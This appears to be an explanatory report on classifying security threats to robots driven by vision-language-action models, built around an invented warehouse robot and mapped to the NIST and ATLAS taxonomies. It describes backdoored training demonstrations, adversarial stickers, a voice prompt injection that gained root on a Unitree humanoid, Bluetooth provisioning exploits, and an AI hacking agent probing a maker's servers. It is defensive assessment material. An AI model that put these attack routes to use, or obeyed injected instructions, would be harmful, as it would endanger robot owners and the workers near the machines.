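# Classifying security threats to robots with learned components, and finding what standard cybersecurity leaves uncovered

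## How a robot with learned components works, and the security terms needed to assess it

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and moves. For decades programmers wrote the rules for this by hand. Many robots now also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A learned component may pick out a carton in a camera image, break a spoken request into steps, or steer an arm directly. Robot security means protecting such a machine against deliberate harm, whereas safety engineers deal with faults and accidents.

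Assessing the security of a robot with learned components requires knowledge from two fields that developed largely separately. Ordinary cybersecurity covers passwords, networks and software. Research on attacks against machine learning covers ways to make a trained model give the wrong output while the computer running it works normally. To tell which field a threat belongs to, an assessor needs some understanding of how the robot turns sensor readings into movement.

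### Sensing, planning and acting

Roboticists describe a robot as a loop of three activities: sensing, planning and acting. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) gives each an input and an output. Sensing takes readings from cameras, satellite positioning and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and produces facts such as where the obstacles are. Planning takes a map and produces a path, usually as a series of waypoints. Acting takes the waypoints and produces commands for the actuators, such as motors and grippers. The robot's movement changes what its sensors detect, and the loop repeats. Some designs plan everything in advance, and others connect a sensor directly to a response. Most modern robots combine the two, so they can follow a planned route across a hall and still brake for a dropped pallet.

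All three activities can now use learned components. Neural networks do much of the object detection in images. For planning, older algorithms search a map for a route, while newer systems add models trained by trial and error, or language models that turn a request into a list of subtasks. For control, the classic method measures the gap between where a joint is and where it should be, and corrects it. Researchers have also trained models to grasp and stack objects. In all these designs, the learned component exchanges data with other components in a form that engineers can read. For example, a detector outputs a list of objects with positions, so an engineer can write a check that rejects any detection of a carton floating in mid-air.

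A vision-language-action (VLA) model does the work of several stages at once, taking camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputting robot actions. It is one kind of policy, which is a model that turns what a robot senses, and any instruction, into movements. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that in an end-to-end VLA the scene description, the reasoning and the plan may never appear explicitly. If they don't, the engineer has no scene description to check for floating cartons and can inspect only the actions the model outputs.

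How much of a vision-language-action (VLA) model's planning can be inspected depends on its design. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) distinguishes single networks from hierarchies, in which one model writes a subtask in plain language or draws a path and another model carries it out. It also describes dual systems, in which a slow vision-language model passes internal numerical features to a fast action module. An assessor told only that a robot "uses a VLA" should ask which design it uses, because a hierarchy leaves an intermediate plan that people and software can inspect.

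### Inside a VLA model

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, break a VLA into three parts. A visual encoder turns each image into lists of numbers that stand for its content. A language backbone, which is a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, combines those numbers with the instruction and often with the positions of the robot's own joints. An action decoder turns the result into motor commands. Written out, the whole model is a probability distribution:

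$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$$

This is the probability of taking action $a_t$ at time $t$, given everything observed so far, $o_{\le t}$, and the instruction $l$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers set during training. Kadam and Parsa count 3 to 7 billion of them in most recent VLAs.

Many models of this size run only a few times a second, but smooth movement needs tens of commands a second. Designers therefore have the model output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions computed from a single observation. GR00T N1, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, computes 16 actions in about 64 milliseconds and issues them at 120 per second, so a full chunk covers about 0.13 seconds. No new image affects the movement while a chunk plays out, and Li and colleagues call this interval a visual "blind spot". A misleading object that stays in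 view still influences the robot throughout the task, because it appears in every new observation.

The computing can happen off the robot. For π0, a VLA with 3.3 billion parameters, Kadam and Parsa list 73 milliseconds per chunk on board and 86 milliseconds off board, a setup used for a mobile robot connected over Wi-Fi. The added delay is small, but the effect on security is larger because the wireless network becomes part of the control loop.

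### Training, fine-tuning and running

Training sets $\theta$. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses $\theta$ and leaves it alone.

Training a VLA usually starts from a model that has already learned from images and text on the internet. Robot demonstrations come next. A demonstration, as *LA4VLA* (2026) describes it, contains camera images, the sequence of actions and an instruction stating the task; often a person has produced it by steering the robot remotely. The model learns from these by imitation. Li and colleagues write the objective as

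$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations and $\tau$ is one recorded run. Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes this quantity as small as possible. In practice that means going through the demonstrations moment by moment and adjusting the parameters so that the action the demonstrator took becomes more probable. Nothing in the formula measures whether the action was a sensible one. If somebody slipped in recordings of an arm dropping its load whenever a certain object was in view, training would fit those recordings along with the rest.

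Most robot companies don't do all of this themselves. They take an open-weight model, whose publisher has released the parameters for download, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on demonstrations from their own robot. Kadam and Parsa call this the default. A common method that takes relatively little compute is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In the version in *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026), the original weights of the vision-language model stay frozen, and training updates only a small set of added parameters and the part that outputs actions. The company's model therefore still contains the supplier's weights unchanged, including anything undesirable already in them.

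An attack on training changes the demonstrations or the weights before the robot is deployed, so the attacker needs access to the data or the supply of models. An attack on the running robot changes the images, other sensor readings or the instruction, but leaves $\theta$ unchanged. For one attack on camera input covered in *Physical AI* (2026), the attacker needs access to the camera view or the scene itself, but no training data.

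Backdoors make the distinction harder to apply. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. The attacker changes the model in training, but the trigger can be an ordinary object that someone holds up to the camera months after delivery, which looks like an attack on the running robot. Comparing the model with a clean copy shows that the fault came from training, since the same object should have no special effect on the clean copy.

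### Assets, threats, vulnerabilities and controls

Security assessors use a small set of terms, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines in a published glossary. The glossary often gives several definitions for a term, and the choice between them matters for robots.

The broadest definition in NIST's *asset* entry is "Anything that has value to a person or organization". For a robot, this includes the hardware, the goods it handles, the recorded demonstrations, the model's weights, and the people who work nearby.

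A threat is a circumstance or event that could harm assets. The usual wording under NIST's *threat* entry also lists the means of harm, which are unauthorised access; destruction, disclosure or modification of information; and denial of service. This list covers a stolen password, but it fits badly when a visitor tapes a patterned sheet to a rack so that a camera-guided arm reaches for the wrong object, because the visitor has not logged in to any system or altered any stored record. NIST also gives a shorter definition without the list, which is better suited to assessing robots.

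A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. One definition under NIST's *vulnerability* entry includes learned components, because it covers any bug, flaw, weakness or exposure that could lead to a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Another definition in the same entry is misleadingly narrow, because it describes an error, flaw or mistake in computer software. A model that misreads a patterned sheet may contain no programming mistake, since the weakness lies in its billions of learned parameters.

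A control is a measure that makes a threat less likely to succeed or limits the harm if it does. Standard security controls are the established ones, such as access control, encryption, code signing, patching and logging. Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to software so that a machine can refuse any program whose signature does not match.

### The three security goals on a robot

Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. Robots collect a lot of it because they carry cameras through homes and workplaces. Liu and colleagues cite VLALeaks, which shows that the robots' models may also expose membership information, letting an outsider infer whether a particular record was in the training data. For a robot trained on a customer's premises, that could reveal something about the customer.

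Integrity means that data and programs stay as their owners intended. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes a demonstration on the MiR-100, a mobile transport robot that can carry up to 250 kg. Its laser scanners feed a safety controller, which cuts power to the motors when an object comes too close. The researchers were able to reach that controller over Wi-Fi and replace its program because the robot used default passwords and its internal network was not divided into separate parts. The robot would still detect obstacles but would no longer stop for them, and the same access could be used to disable the emergency stop. The manufacturer acknowledged the problem and has since fixed it.

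Availability means the system works when people need it. *AttackVLA*, discussed in *Physical AI*, ran existing attacks against VLAs in simulation and on real robots, and most of them froze the robot or caused untargeted failures. In those tests, it was easier to stop or spoil a robot's work than to make it perform a movement the attacker chose. A frozen robot still does harm if it blocks an aisle or holds something heavy over a workbench.

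ASPR's *Appendix B*, a glossary from the US agency for public health emergencies, uses a common scheme that grades such losses as low, moderate or high for each type of information. The scheme suits an office network. Zhu and colleagues argue that close contact between robots and people adds requirements beyond the classic goals. In the MiR-100's case, the information at stake was one small program, but its loss of integrity could have made a loaded vehicle hit someone's legs.

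### Harm with every file intact

Every weakness in the MiR-100 case has a standard remedy, and so does the weakness in a better-known case that Neupane and colleagues recount. In 2015, hackers took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while someone was driving it. The head unit lacked code signing, so the hackers could reprogram a chip and send instructions to the steering and brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

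Neupane and colleagues also describe a 2020 demonstration in which researchers slightly altered a speed limit sign. The camera system in Tesla cars misread the sign, and the cars sped up by 50 miles per hour. Nobody had tampered with the cars' software or network, so every code signature check would have passed, and encryption would have protected the incorrect reading in transit. The camera itself worked, in that it recorded the altered sign as it looked.

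The central difficulty in assessing a robot with learned components is that someone can drive a learned component to a harmful output while its code, files and network are all intact. Liu and colleagues make the same observation about robots built on large models, where an attacker may not need to break into a motor controller if manipulating the information the model relies on is enough. In such an attack, only the output loses its integrity in the classical sense, and standard controls do not check whether an output is right.

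Standard controls matter just as much on such robots. A model's weights are a file, which an owner can sign and restrict like any other. Zhu and colleagues also found in 2021 that robots typically lacked firewalls, hardened endpoints and encrypted communication. An intruder has little reason to alter signs when those protections are missing. Newer products may be better protected, but the assessor still has to check whether a standard control stops each threat.

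Awareness of the newer kind of threat has been uneven. *AI Security Threats against Pervasive Robotic Systems* (Mittal and Chen, 2023) reports a survey of university students in 2021 and 2022, who were told about an experiment in which stickers on road signs made an autonomous vehicle misread the signs. Of the first-year students, 86% were surprised that this was possible. Of the fourth-year computer science students who answered, 96% knew of no way to protect a robot's AI against it. Working engineers today may know more, but the survey gives no evidence either way.

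### An invented warehouse robot

The invented robot below illustrates the assessor's job. It has wheels and one arm, and it fetches goods from racks in a warehouse where people also work. Each of its features has counterparts in real products or research.

| Part | What it does | Learned component? |
|---|---|---|
| Two cameras, one on a mast and one at the wrist | Supply images to the VLA model | No |
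| Lidar | Measures distances for the map and the route planner | No |
| Speech recogniser | Turns spoken commands into text | Yes |
| Route planner | Drives the wheels between racks | No |
| VLA model | At the rack, turns images and the instruction into movements of the arm and small movements of the wheels | Yes |
| Wi-Fi link to a fleet server | Carries jobs, logs, and updates to software and model | No |
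| Safety-rated scanner | Stops the wheels when something comes too close | No |

The VLA is a single-network model with open weights. The robot's maker downloaded it and fine-tuned it with LoRA on 5,000 demonstrations, which operators recorded by steering the arm remotely. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, was trained on 970,000 episodes, but fine-tuning needs far less data than pretraining, and some research systems have learned a task from 50 demonstrations. The model runs on a desktop-class graphics processor inside the robot, so losing the Wi-Fi connection does not interrupt a movement. Because the original weights are public, an attacker can study a model very similar to the robot's without going near the warehouse.

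The scanner is separate from the lidar and the main computer. It acts directly on the wheel drives, so the robot should not roll into a person the scanner detects, whatever the VLA model outputs. But the scanner is not connected to the arm. When a worker steps up to the rack, the wheels stop while the arm keeps following the VLA model with the worker in reach.

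## Listing the ways into the robot

To find out how someone could make that arm move wrongly, an assessor needs a list of everything that can influence it. Software security teams usually build such a list from a data-flow diagram, and the method also works for robots. The assessor draws each component as a box and each transfer of data or commands as an arrow. Some arrows cross a trust boundary, where data or commands pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system. The assessor marks each crossing and notes who can reach it and what access they need, such as a password, a place within radio range, or five minutes alone with the machine.

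In a diagram of an office network, nearly every arrow stands for data packets. A robot also takes in light and sound, and those arrows start outside the machine. The warehouse company owns the camera on the mast but doesn't control everything that comes into its view, so a trust boundary runs across the lens. Asking who controls the input to a part, rather than who owns the part, helps place the boundaries correctly. Other arrows, from the demonstrations and the supplier's weights, start long before delivery.

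### The warehouse robot's trust boundaries

The assessor walks round the robot with the installer and finds a Bluetooth interface that is missing from the parts list. The installer's phone used it to give the robot the Wi-Fi password, and nobody switched it off afterwards. The crossings below include this interface.

| What crosses the boundary | Who can reach it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The scene, through the cameras, to the VLA model | Workers, visitors, anyone whose cartons end up on the racks | An object or printed sheet in view |
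| Reflected light, to the lidar and the safety scanner | Anyone with a line of sight | An obstacle, or a device that emits false light signals |
| Voices, through the speech recogniser, to the VLA model | Anyone within earshot, including over a loudspeaker | None beyond being heard |
| Wi-Fi settings, over Bluetooth, to the main computer | Anyone in Bluetooth range, and other robots | Whatever the set-up interface demands |
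| Wi-Fi traffic to and from the main computer | Staff, guests, someone in the car park | The network password, or a flaw that makes it unnecessary |
| Jobs and written instructions from the fleet server | Warehouse IT staff, the maker's support staff | An account on the server |
| Updates to software and model | The maker's release engineers, anyone who obtains their keys | The ability to produce an update that the robot accepts |
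| Original weights from the model's publisher | The publisher, anyone who can alter the download | Write access to the files before fine-tuning |
| Demonstrations used in fine-tuning | The operators who steered the arm, staff who manage the storage | A turn at the controls, or write access to the recordings |
| Commands from the main computer to the motor drives | Any program on that computer, anyone who opens the cover | Control of one program, or a cable |
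| Data through the service ports | Cleaners, maintenance contractors, night staff | A few minutes alone with the robot |
| Logs and camera images leaving the robot | Anyone who can read the server or listen on the network | Read access |

These rows begin the threat register, the assessor's table of threats. The assessor later adds each threat's class, its effect and the controls that apply.

Drawing the arrows shows where sources of different trustworthiness mix. The VLA model receives written instructions from the fleet server and transcribed speech through the same text input. Sending written instructions requires an account, but a delivery driver can supply speech by talking near the robot. Unless the maker labels the two sources or restricts what speech may request, text arriving through that input can be trusted no more than the driver's speech.

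Some boundaries lie inside a robot, such as the one between the warehouse robot's main computer and its safety scanner, which deserves more trust. The MiR-100's safety controller also deserved more trust than the main computer, yet researchers could reach it over Wi-Fi. The assessor should therefore check whether the warehouse robot's main computer has any connection to the scanner's settings. If it does, an intruder on the main computer may be able to disable the stop.

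### Ports, messages, motors and updates

Several of these ways in, including hardware tampering, would exist on a robot with no learned components. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese maker Unitree, and found exposed debug connectors and accessible serial ports. Engineers use such ports to inspect a computer during development, and an intruder with a cable may be able to use them too. A warehouse robot is easier to reach than a server, which usually sits in a locked room, because the robot spends the night at a charging point that cleaners walk past.

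Messages between the robot's own programs are another way in. Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of software libraries and tools. A program publishes messages to a named topic, such as camera images or wheel speeds, and every program subscribed to that topic receives them. The first version of ROS had no authentication, so any program that could reach the network could publish a wheel speed. ROS 2 normally sends its messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industrial standard that offers authentication and encryption, but developers have to switch these on.

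The G1 also uses DDS internally, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found its messages unencrypted. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, republishes a later entry from the public catalogue of known flaws, *CVE-2026-76639* (2026). It describes a bridge on the G1 that passed messages from the local network onto this internal message system without authentication. The robot's chatbot service also accepted uploaded files without properly checking where it would save them. Together with a poorly protected key, these weaknesses let someone on the same network run any command as root, the account with unlimited rights. The flaw was in the chatbot service but did not involve machine learning, because the attacker never had to influence the language model's output.

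An intruder who controls the main computer can send commands straight to the motors. A motor drive typically executes any well-formed command, whichever program sent it. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) reports that researchers gained remote control of a Unitree robot, then bypassed its official controller to drive the motors directly. Software limits on movement offer little protection against an intruder with that access. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk by Qu, Xu and Xiao, describes altering the software of a consumer version of Unitree's G1 to unlock movements the company had disabled. If the warehouse robot's arm has a speed limit only in the main computer's software, the assessor should assume that an intruder with root access can remove it.

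Updates deserve particular attention because the robot is built to accept them. Unitree encrypted its firmware, the software stored on the robot, but an attacker could obtain the material needed to recover the key. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the attacker could then alter an update and the robot would trust it. The entry covers all Unitree products as of 26 February 2026. It also notes that nobody had yet publicly documented a way to insert an altered update into the delivery process, so an attacker still needed a route to the robot. The warehouse robot receives model updates through the same channel as its firmware, so such a flaw would let an attacker replace the VLA model without touching the training data.

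### What researchers found in Unitree's robots

Unitree's robots are the best-documented case of such weaknesses in current machines. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues analysed the G1's firmware, reverse-engineered the program that supervises its other services, recorded its network traffic and tested its Bluetooth interface. Makris and Finisterre had already found the most serious flaw, which is in the procedure that connects a new robot to Wi-Fi.

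The procedure works much like the warehouse robot's. A phone sends the network's name and password over Bluetooth, encrypted. Unitree had built the same encryption key into every robot of several models, so anyone who extracted it from one could use it on the rest. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that the robot's only other check was whether the sender could encrypt a fixed word with that key. The robot then passed the network name and password to a script running as root without checking them for hidden commands, so an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control.

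*CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the hacker group AHA!'s record of the flaw, lists the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), a separate study of the Go2, also reports the fixed key and the predictable check, and finds that an attacker who records the set-up traffic can decrypt the customer's Wi-Fi password. In the warehouse, a weakness in the table's Bluetooth row would then let an attacker in through the Wi-Fi row as well.

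Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could search for others in Bluetooth range and take them over automatically. In 2025 this was a reasonable inference from the flaw, and AHA! presented it as a scenario. Stronger evidence came a year later, when the researcher Olivier Laflamme found a different Bluetooth route into the G1 and, according to Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026), tested spread between two robots in the same room. How far an infection would travel through a working fleet remains unknown. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech research institute CIIRC, likewise describes the risk as publicly documented but not yet independently replicated at scale across firmware versions. The two-robot test is still enough to justify listing "other robots" among those who can reach the Bluetooth interface.

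The evidence on outgoing data does not fully support Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' description of the G1 as a "trojan horse" that continuously sends sensor data to servers in China without telling its operator. On 9 September 2025, they captured ten minutes of traffic, reading the data just before the robot encrypted it. Every five minutes, the robot sent a report of about 4.5 KB containing battery readings, its orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, a list of running services, and figures on computing load. Other streams inside the robot carried sound, video and lidar data, which someone on the local network could intercept passively. The researchers acknowledge that their limited inspection could not confirm that sound or images went to the servers.

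They give a rate of about 1,030 kilobits per second for the main connection during the capture, but a 4.5 KB report every 300 seconds averages only roughly 0.12 kilobits per second. Short bursts might account for the gap, or the connection may have carried data that the capture did not decode. A longer recording would help show which. For the warehouse, this means that encrypting an outgoing link prevents strangers from reading the data but also hides it from the owner.

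The researchers also installed an AI hacking agent on the G1 to see whether a captured robot could attack its maker's servers. The agent mapped the connections and attempted logins, but the servers rejected anonymous access and the researchers chose not to use the certificates it had found, so the experiment covered only the preparation for an attack. Alias Robotics, the lead author's company, develops the agent and has an interest in showing what it can do. The paper also rates the G1's security as the most mature its authors had seen in commercial robotics, but the supporting table lists the robot as having no hardcoded secrets, which contradicts the paper's main finding.

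### The maker's response, and what was fixed

Unitree had faced a similar report in April 2025, when Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* described a hidden remote-access route in one of its robots. This was an ordinary software backdoor, not one trained into a model. Unitree replied that its newer robots, including the Go2 and the humanoids, had a more secure version and were unaffected. That may well have been true of this backdoor, but the Bluetooth flaw made public five months later affected those same robots.

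The researchers first contacted Unitree about the Bluetooth flaw in May 2025. According to AHA!'s timeline, the company indicated in July that a fix might take years. The researchers told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree stopped responding that month, and they published in September. On 29 September, Unitree stated that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. AHA! checked on 7 October and found that recent updates did not address the flaw. Both statements could be true if the fixes existed but had not been released. AHA!'s timeline ends there and lists no version that fixes the flaw.

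Laflamme had a better experience with Unitree in 2026. His Bluetooth route relied partly on Unitree's cloud service, which decrypted a robot's key for any logged-in user without checking who owned the robot. Paganini reports that Unitree added the ownership check between July and early August and paid Laflamme $5,000 for his findings. The remaining flaws were in the firmware, where repairs take longer. One was again in the Wi-Fi set-up, which inserted text from an overlong password into a settings file without sanitizing the text.

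At the end of August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not verify from Unitree's guidance that any release fixed the firmware flaws. In October, HOL's tracker entry *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* (2026) still listed no fix and no known use by criminals. Based on the public record, Unitree had repaired its cloud service by late 2026, but owners had no confirmed firmware fix to install. In 2025, the founder of Alias Robotics had advised owners to switch off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network. That advice still makes sense and would be easy for the warehouse company to follow.

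Researchers study Unitree's robots largely because they can afford to buy them, so these findings don't show that Unitree is the least secure maker. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) compares six platforms and finds large differences. One of the six has no published independent audit, no catalogued flaws, and no public description of how it handles encryption or keys. An assessor who searched for known flaws in that robot would find none, and could easily mistake the lack of examination for good security.

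### A spoken command as the way in

All the flaws described so far came through ports, radios and network services. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk by Qu and colleagues from the security research company DARKNAVY at the hacker conference 39C3, describes an attack through the language-model agent built into a Unitree humanoid. They report that a single spoken or typed sentence to the agent let them gain root access to the robot's computer. This is prompt injection, the placing of instructions in a language model's input so that it follows them against the operator's intent. The researchers also describe a flaw in Unitree's cloud management that extended the attack to any G1 connected to the internet.

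The press reported a more dramatic version. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) describes Qu and Xu taking over one robot by voice at GEEKCon, a hacking contest held in Shanghai in late 2025, and using it to infect a second robot that was offline. The second takeover reportedly took less than three minutes and used NFC, the short-range radio in contactless payment cards. A hijacked robot then punched a mannequin to the ground.

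Qiao's reporting for the news outlet Yicai supports the takeover itself. Qu took control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute in front of a Yicai reporter, and the robot rushed at the reporter swinging its fist. The article does not mention a spoken command, so the voice entry depends on the group's own account. The evidence for the spread to an offline robot is weaker still, because the group's summary of the talk leaves it out. The summary lists Bluetooth and LoRa, another kind of radio link, as the short-range routes. NFC normally works over a few centimetres, so the press may have confused it with one of those.

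The contest doesn't provide independent confirmation either. GEEKCON (2025) lists an award to Qu and Xu for remotely hijacking robots through several previously unknown flaws, but DARKNAVY founded and organises the event. Its rules keep the details secret until manufacturers have fixed the flaws, which is responsible but means outsiders cannot yet check the demonstration.

Whether speech could do the same to the warehouse robot depends on how the robot processes it. The G1's agent evidently had some way to turn the language model's output into commands on the computer. The warehouse robot's speech recogniser passes text to a VLA model that outputs only movements. A malicious spoken command might send the arm to the wrong place, but it would not by itself give anyone root access. If the maker later adds a chatbot that can change settings or run diagnostic programs, the assessor must redraw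 the arrows leading from the microphone and reconsider that row.

### When the drawing shows only the network

Suppose the warehouse company gives the job to its IT department, which draws the Wi-Fi, the fleet server, the update channel and, having read about Unitree, the Bluetooth interface. These all belong on the drawing, and they all involve the network. Published lists would encourage this focus. *Hacking Embodied AI*, by the security company Recorded Future, names cloud-dependent telemetry, wireless set-up interfaces and centralised control as design decisions that give attackers entry points.

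The team's drawing shows the camera as a box inside the trusted area, with an arrow to the VLA model. No arrow leads into the camera, so nobody asks who can change what is in its view. The drawing omits the training demonstrations because operators recorded them at the maker's premises before the warehouse bought the robot. The team could secure every connection it drew and still fail to list two threats: a visitor who puts a patterned sheet in front of the camera, and a contractor who slips harmful recordings into the training set.

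The team can use the symbols in the VLA formulas as a checklist to catch the omission. They should be able to follow arrows from the observations $o_{\le t}$, the instruction $l$, the parameters $\theta$ and the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ back to a person or organisation outside the robot. On the network-only drawing, the arrows from $l$ lead to users of the fleet server but not to anyone speaking nearby. The arrows from $\theta$ lead to the maker's update engineers but not to the publisher of the open-weight model. The arrows from $o_{\le t}$ stop at the camera, and $\mathcal{D}$ has no arrow.

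The team can fill in most of this by standing beside the robot and noting who walks past, who talks there and whose cartons come into view. For $\mathcal{D}$, it has to ask the maker who recorded the 5,000 demonstrations, where the files were stored before fine-tuning, and who could change them.

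## Choosing a scheme for classifying the threats

The assessor now knows who can reach which part of the warehouse robot. The next step is to classify the threats by a property such as the attacker's goal or the component the attack reaches. Researchers and public bodies have published several schemes that sort threats by different properties, so the choice of scheme determines which facts about an attack the assessor records.

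An assessor can use a published scheme to find threats missing from the register, by going through its classes and asking whether anyone could carry out each kind of attack on this robot. NIST's scheme, for example, includes the energy-latency attack, in which someone feeds a model inputs that take unusually long to process. None of the twelve rows in the warehouse register covers delay. But an arm that waits for its next action chunk could stop mid-reach while holding a heavy carton, so the assessor adds that threat to the register.

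Shared classes also help people compare reports. If one warehouse reports a "camera fault" and another reports "hacking" after the same trick with a printed sheet, the robot's maker may never connect the two. Knowing the class also narrows the choice of controls, since a patch can fix the script that reads a Wi-Fi password but has no effect on a sheet of paper taped to a rack.

A hypothetical attack makes the schemes easier to compare. Suppose each bay in the warehouse has a numbered sign, and the VLA model uses the signs to find the bay named in its instruction. A visitor puts a printed sticker on the sign for bay 12. People can still read the number, but the arm reaches into bay 13, where a worker is restocking. The visitor designed the sticker at home, using the public weights of the original model, and never connected to the robot.

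### NIST's scheme for attacks on machine learning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST as AI 100-2, classifies attacks on machine learning by five properties. It is meant to give security staff and machine learning researchers a common vocabulary, because the two groups often use different words for the same thing.

The first property is the type of system. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to its input, as when a detector labels part of an image "carton". Generative AI produces new content, such as text. The second property is the stage at which the attacker acts, either training or deployment. The third is the attacker's goal. Three possible goals correspond to the three security goals: an availability breakdown, an integrity violation, which here means wrong outputs, and a privacy compromise. For generative AI, a fourth goal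 is misuse, which means bypassing the restrictions on what a model may do. The last two properties are what the attacker can control and what the attacker knows.

For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities. The examples from the warehouse are additions.

| Capability | Meaning | Who might have it in the warehouse case |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or changes training samples | A contractor who adds recordings to the 5,000 demonstrations |
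| Model control | The attacker changes the model's parameters | Someone who alters the original weights before the maker downloads them |
| Testing data control | The attacker changes what the deployed model receives | The visitor with the sticker |
| Label limit | The attacker cannot choose the labels of the poisoned samples | Someone who places odd objects in the scene while an honest operator steers the arm |
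| Source code control | The attacker changes the training code or a library it uses | A contributor to an open-source library that the maker relies on |
| Query access | The attacker submits inputs and sees the outputs | Someone who speaks to the robot and watches what the arm does |

Label limit is a restriction on the attacker, but it belongs in the list because it separates two kinds of poisoning that need different checks. Reviewing the operators' movements would not reveal the odd objects, since the operators did nothing wrong.

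An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the system, to black-box, where they know little or nothing about its internals. Gray-box covers the cases in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. The visitor with the sticker is a gray-box attacker, because the original weights are public but the parts that the maker trained on its own demonstrations are not.

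Each class of attack has an identifier that starts with "NISTAML". The classes that matter most for a robot are these:

| Class | Identifier | Goal or heading in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | NISTAML.022 | Integrity |
| Black-box evasion | NISTAML.025 | Integrity |
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Availability; for generative AI also integrity |
| Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 | Integrity |
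| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | Integrity; for generative AI also privacy |
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.011, .026 and .051 | Availability, integrity and supply chain respectively |
| Energy-latency | NISTAML.014 | Availability |
| Prompt injection | NISTAML.018 | Availability, integrity, privacy and misuse |
| Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 | Availability, integrity and privacy |
| Model extraction | NISTAML.031 | Privacy |
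| Membership inference | NISTAML.033 | Privacy |

The register needs a separate column for the goal, because an identifier does not always show which goal is meant. Prompt injection has the same identifier under four goals, while model poisoning has a different one under each goal. The word "privacy" also needs translating, because Vassilev and colleagues use it for what security staff usually call confidentiality, including the theft of a model's weights.

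Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave attacks on the platform that runs an AI system to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Five of the register's twelve rows describe such attacks, so they get no identifier from the scheme. These rows cover the Bluetooth settings, the Wi-Fi traffic, the commands to the motors, the service ports, and the data that leaves the robot. A sixth row, light aimed at the lidar and the safety scanner, falls outside the scheme because neither sensor feeds a learned component.

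### A VLA model fits both halves of the scheme

The split between predictive and generative AI is hard to apply to the warehouse robot. The index lists evasion only under predictive AI and prompt injection only under generative AI, but the VLA model is open to both because it takes in images as well as instructions.

An assessor who knows that the model contains a large language model will probably turn to the generative half, which lists poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection but has no class for the sticker. An assessor who thinks of the model as a vision system will find the class for the sticker but miss the one for the malicious instruction.

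The report does not require this choice. Vassilev and colleagues note that generative models can also do predictive tasks, and they describe the resilience of models that combine several kinds of data as an open problem. Some of the studies they cite suggest that combining images with text makes a model harder to attack, while others show attacks on all the inputs at once. For a VLA model, it is safest to go through both halves and keep every class of attack that someone could carry out.

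### ATLAS and the steps of an attack

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, instead catalogues what attackers do to AI systems, step by step, in *ATLAS* (2020). ATLAS follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary computer networks. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at some point in the attack, such as gaining initial access, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Release 2026.07 of ATLAS has 16 tactics.

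One case study shows how the steps fit together. Researchers wanted to get malicious web traffic past a machine-learning detector. They found a published paper on a similar detector and collected about 33 million harmless and 27 million malicious packet headers. They used these to train their own detector as a stand-in for the target. They then removed fields from malicious packets and adjusted the packets in test queries until they got through. They used the finished packets against the real detector only in the last step, and it classed them as harmless. MITRE records each step with its tactic, its technique and the step that follows.

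The sticker attack breaks down similarly. The visitor obtains the public model (AML.T0002.001), uses it as a stand-in for the robot's model (AML.T0005.002), and designs a pattern that should work on both (AML.T0043.002). Printing the sticker comes under Physical Countermeasures (AML.T0008.003), which mentions patterns on stickers and T-shirts as well as laser pointers aimed at sensors. Putting it on the sign is Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041), which covers any influence on a model through the place where it collects its data. The arm's mistake results from Evade AI Model (AML.T0015).

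In this breakdown, most of the attack takes place in the visitor's home. MITRE notes that offline preparation is difficult to mitigate. The warehouse company can act only once the visitor enters the aisle, so it gains little from monitoring the robot's network for signs of this attack.

### Maturity, platforms and harm in ATLAS

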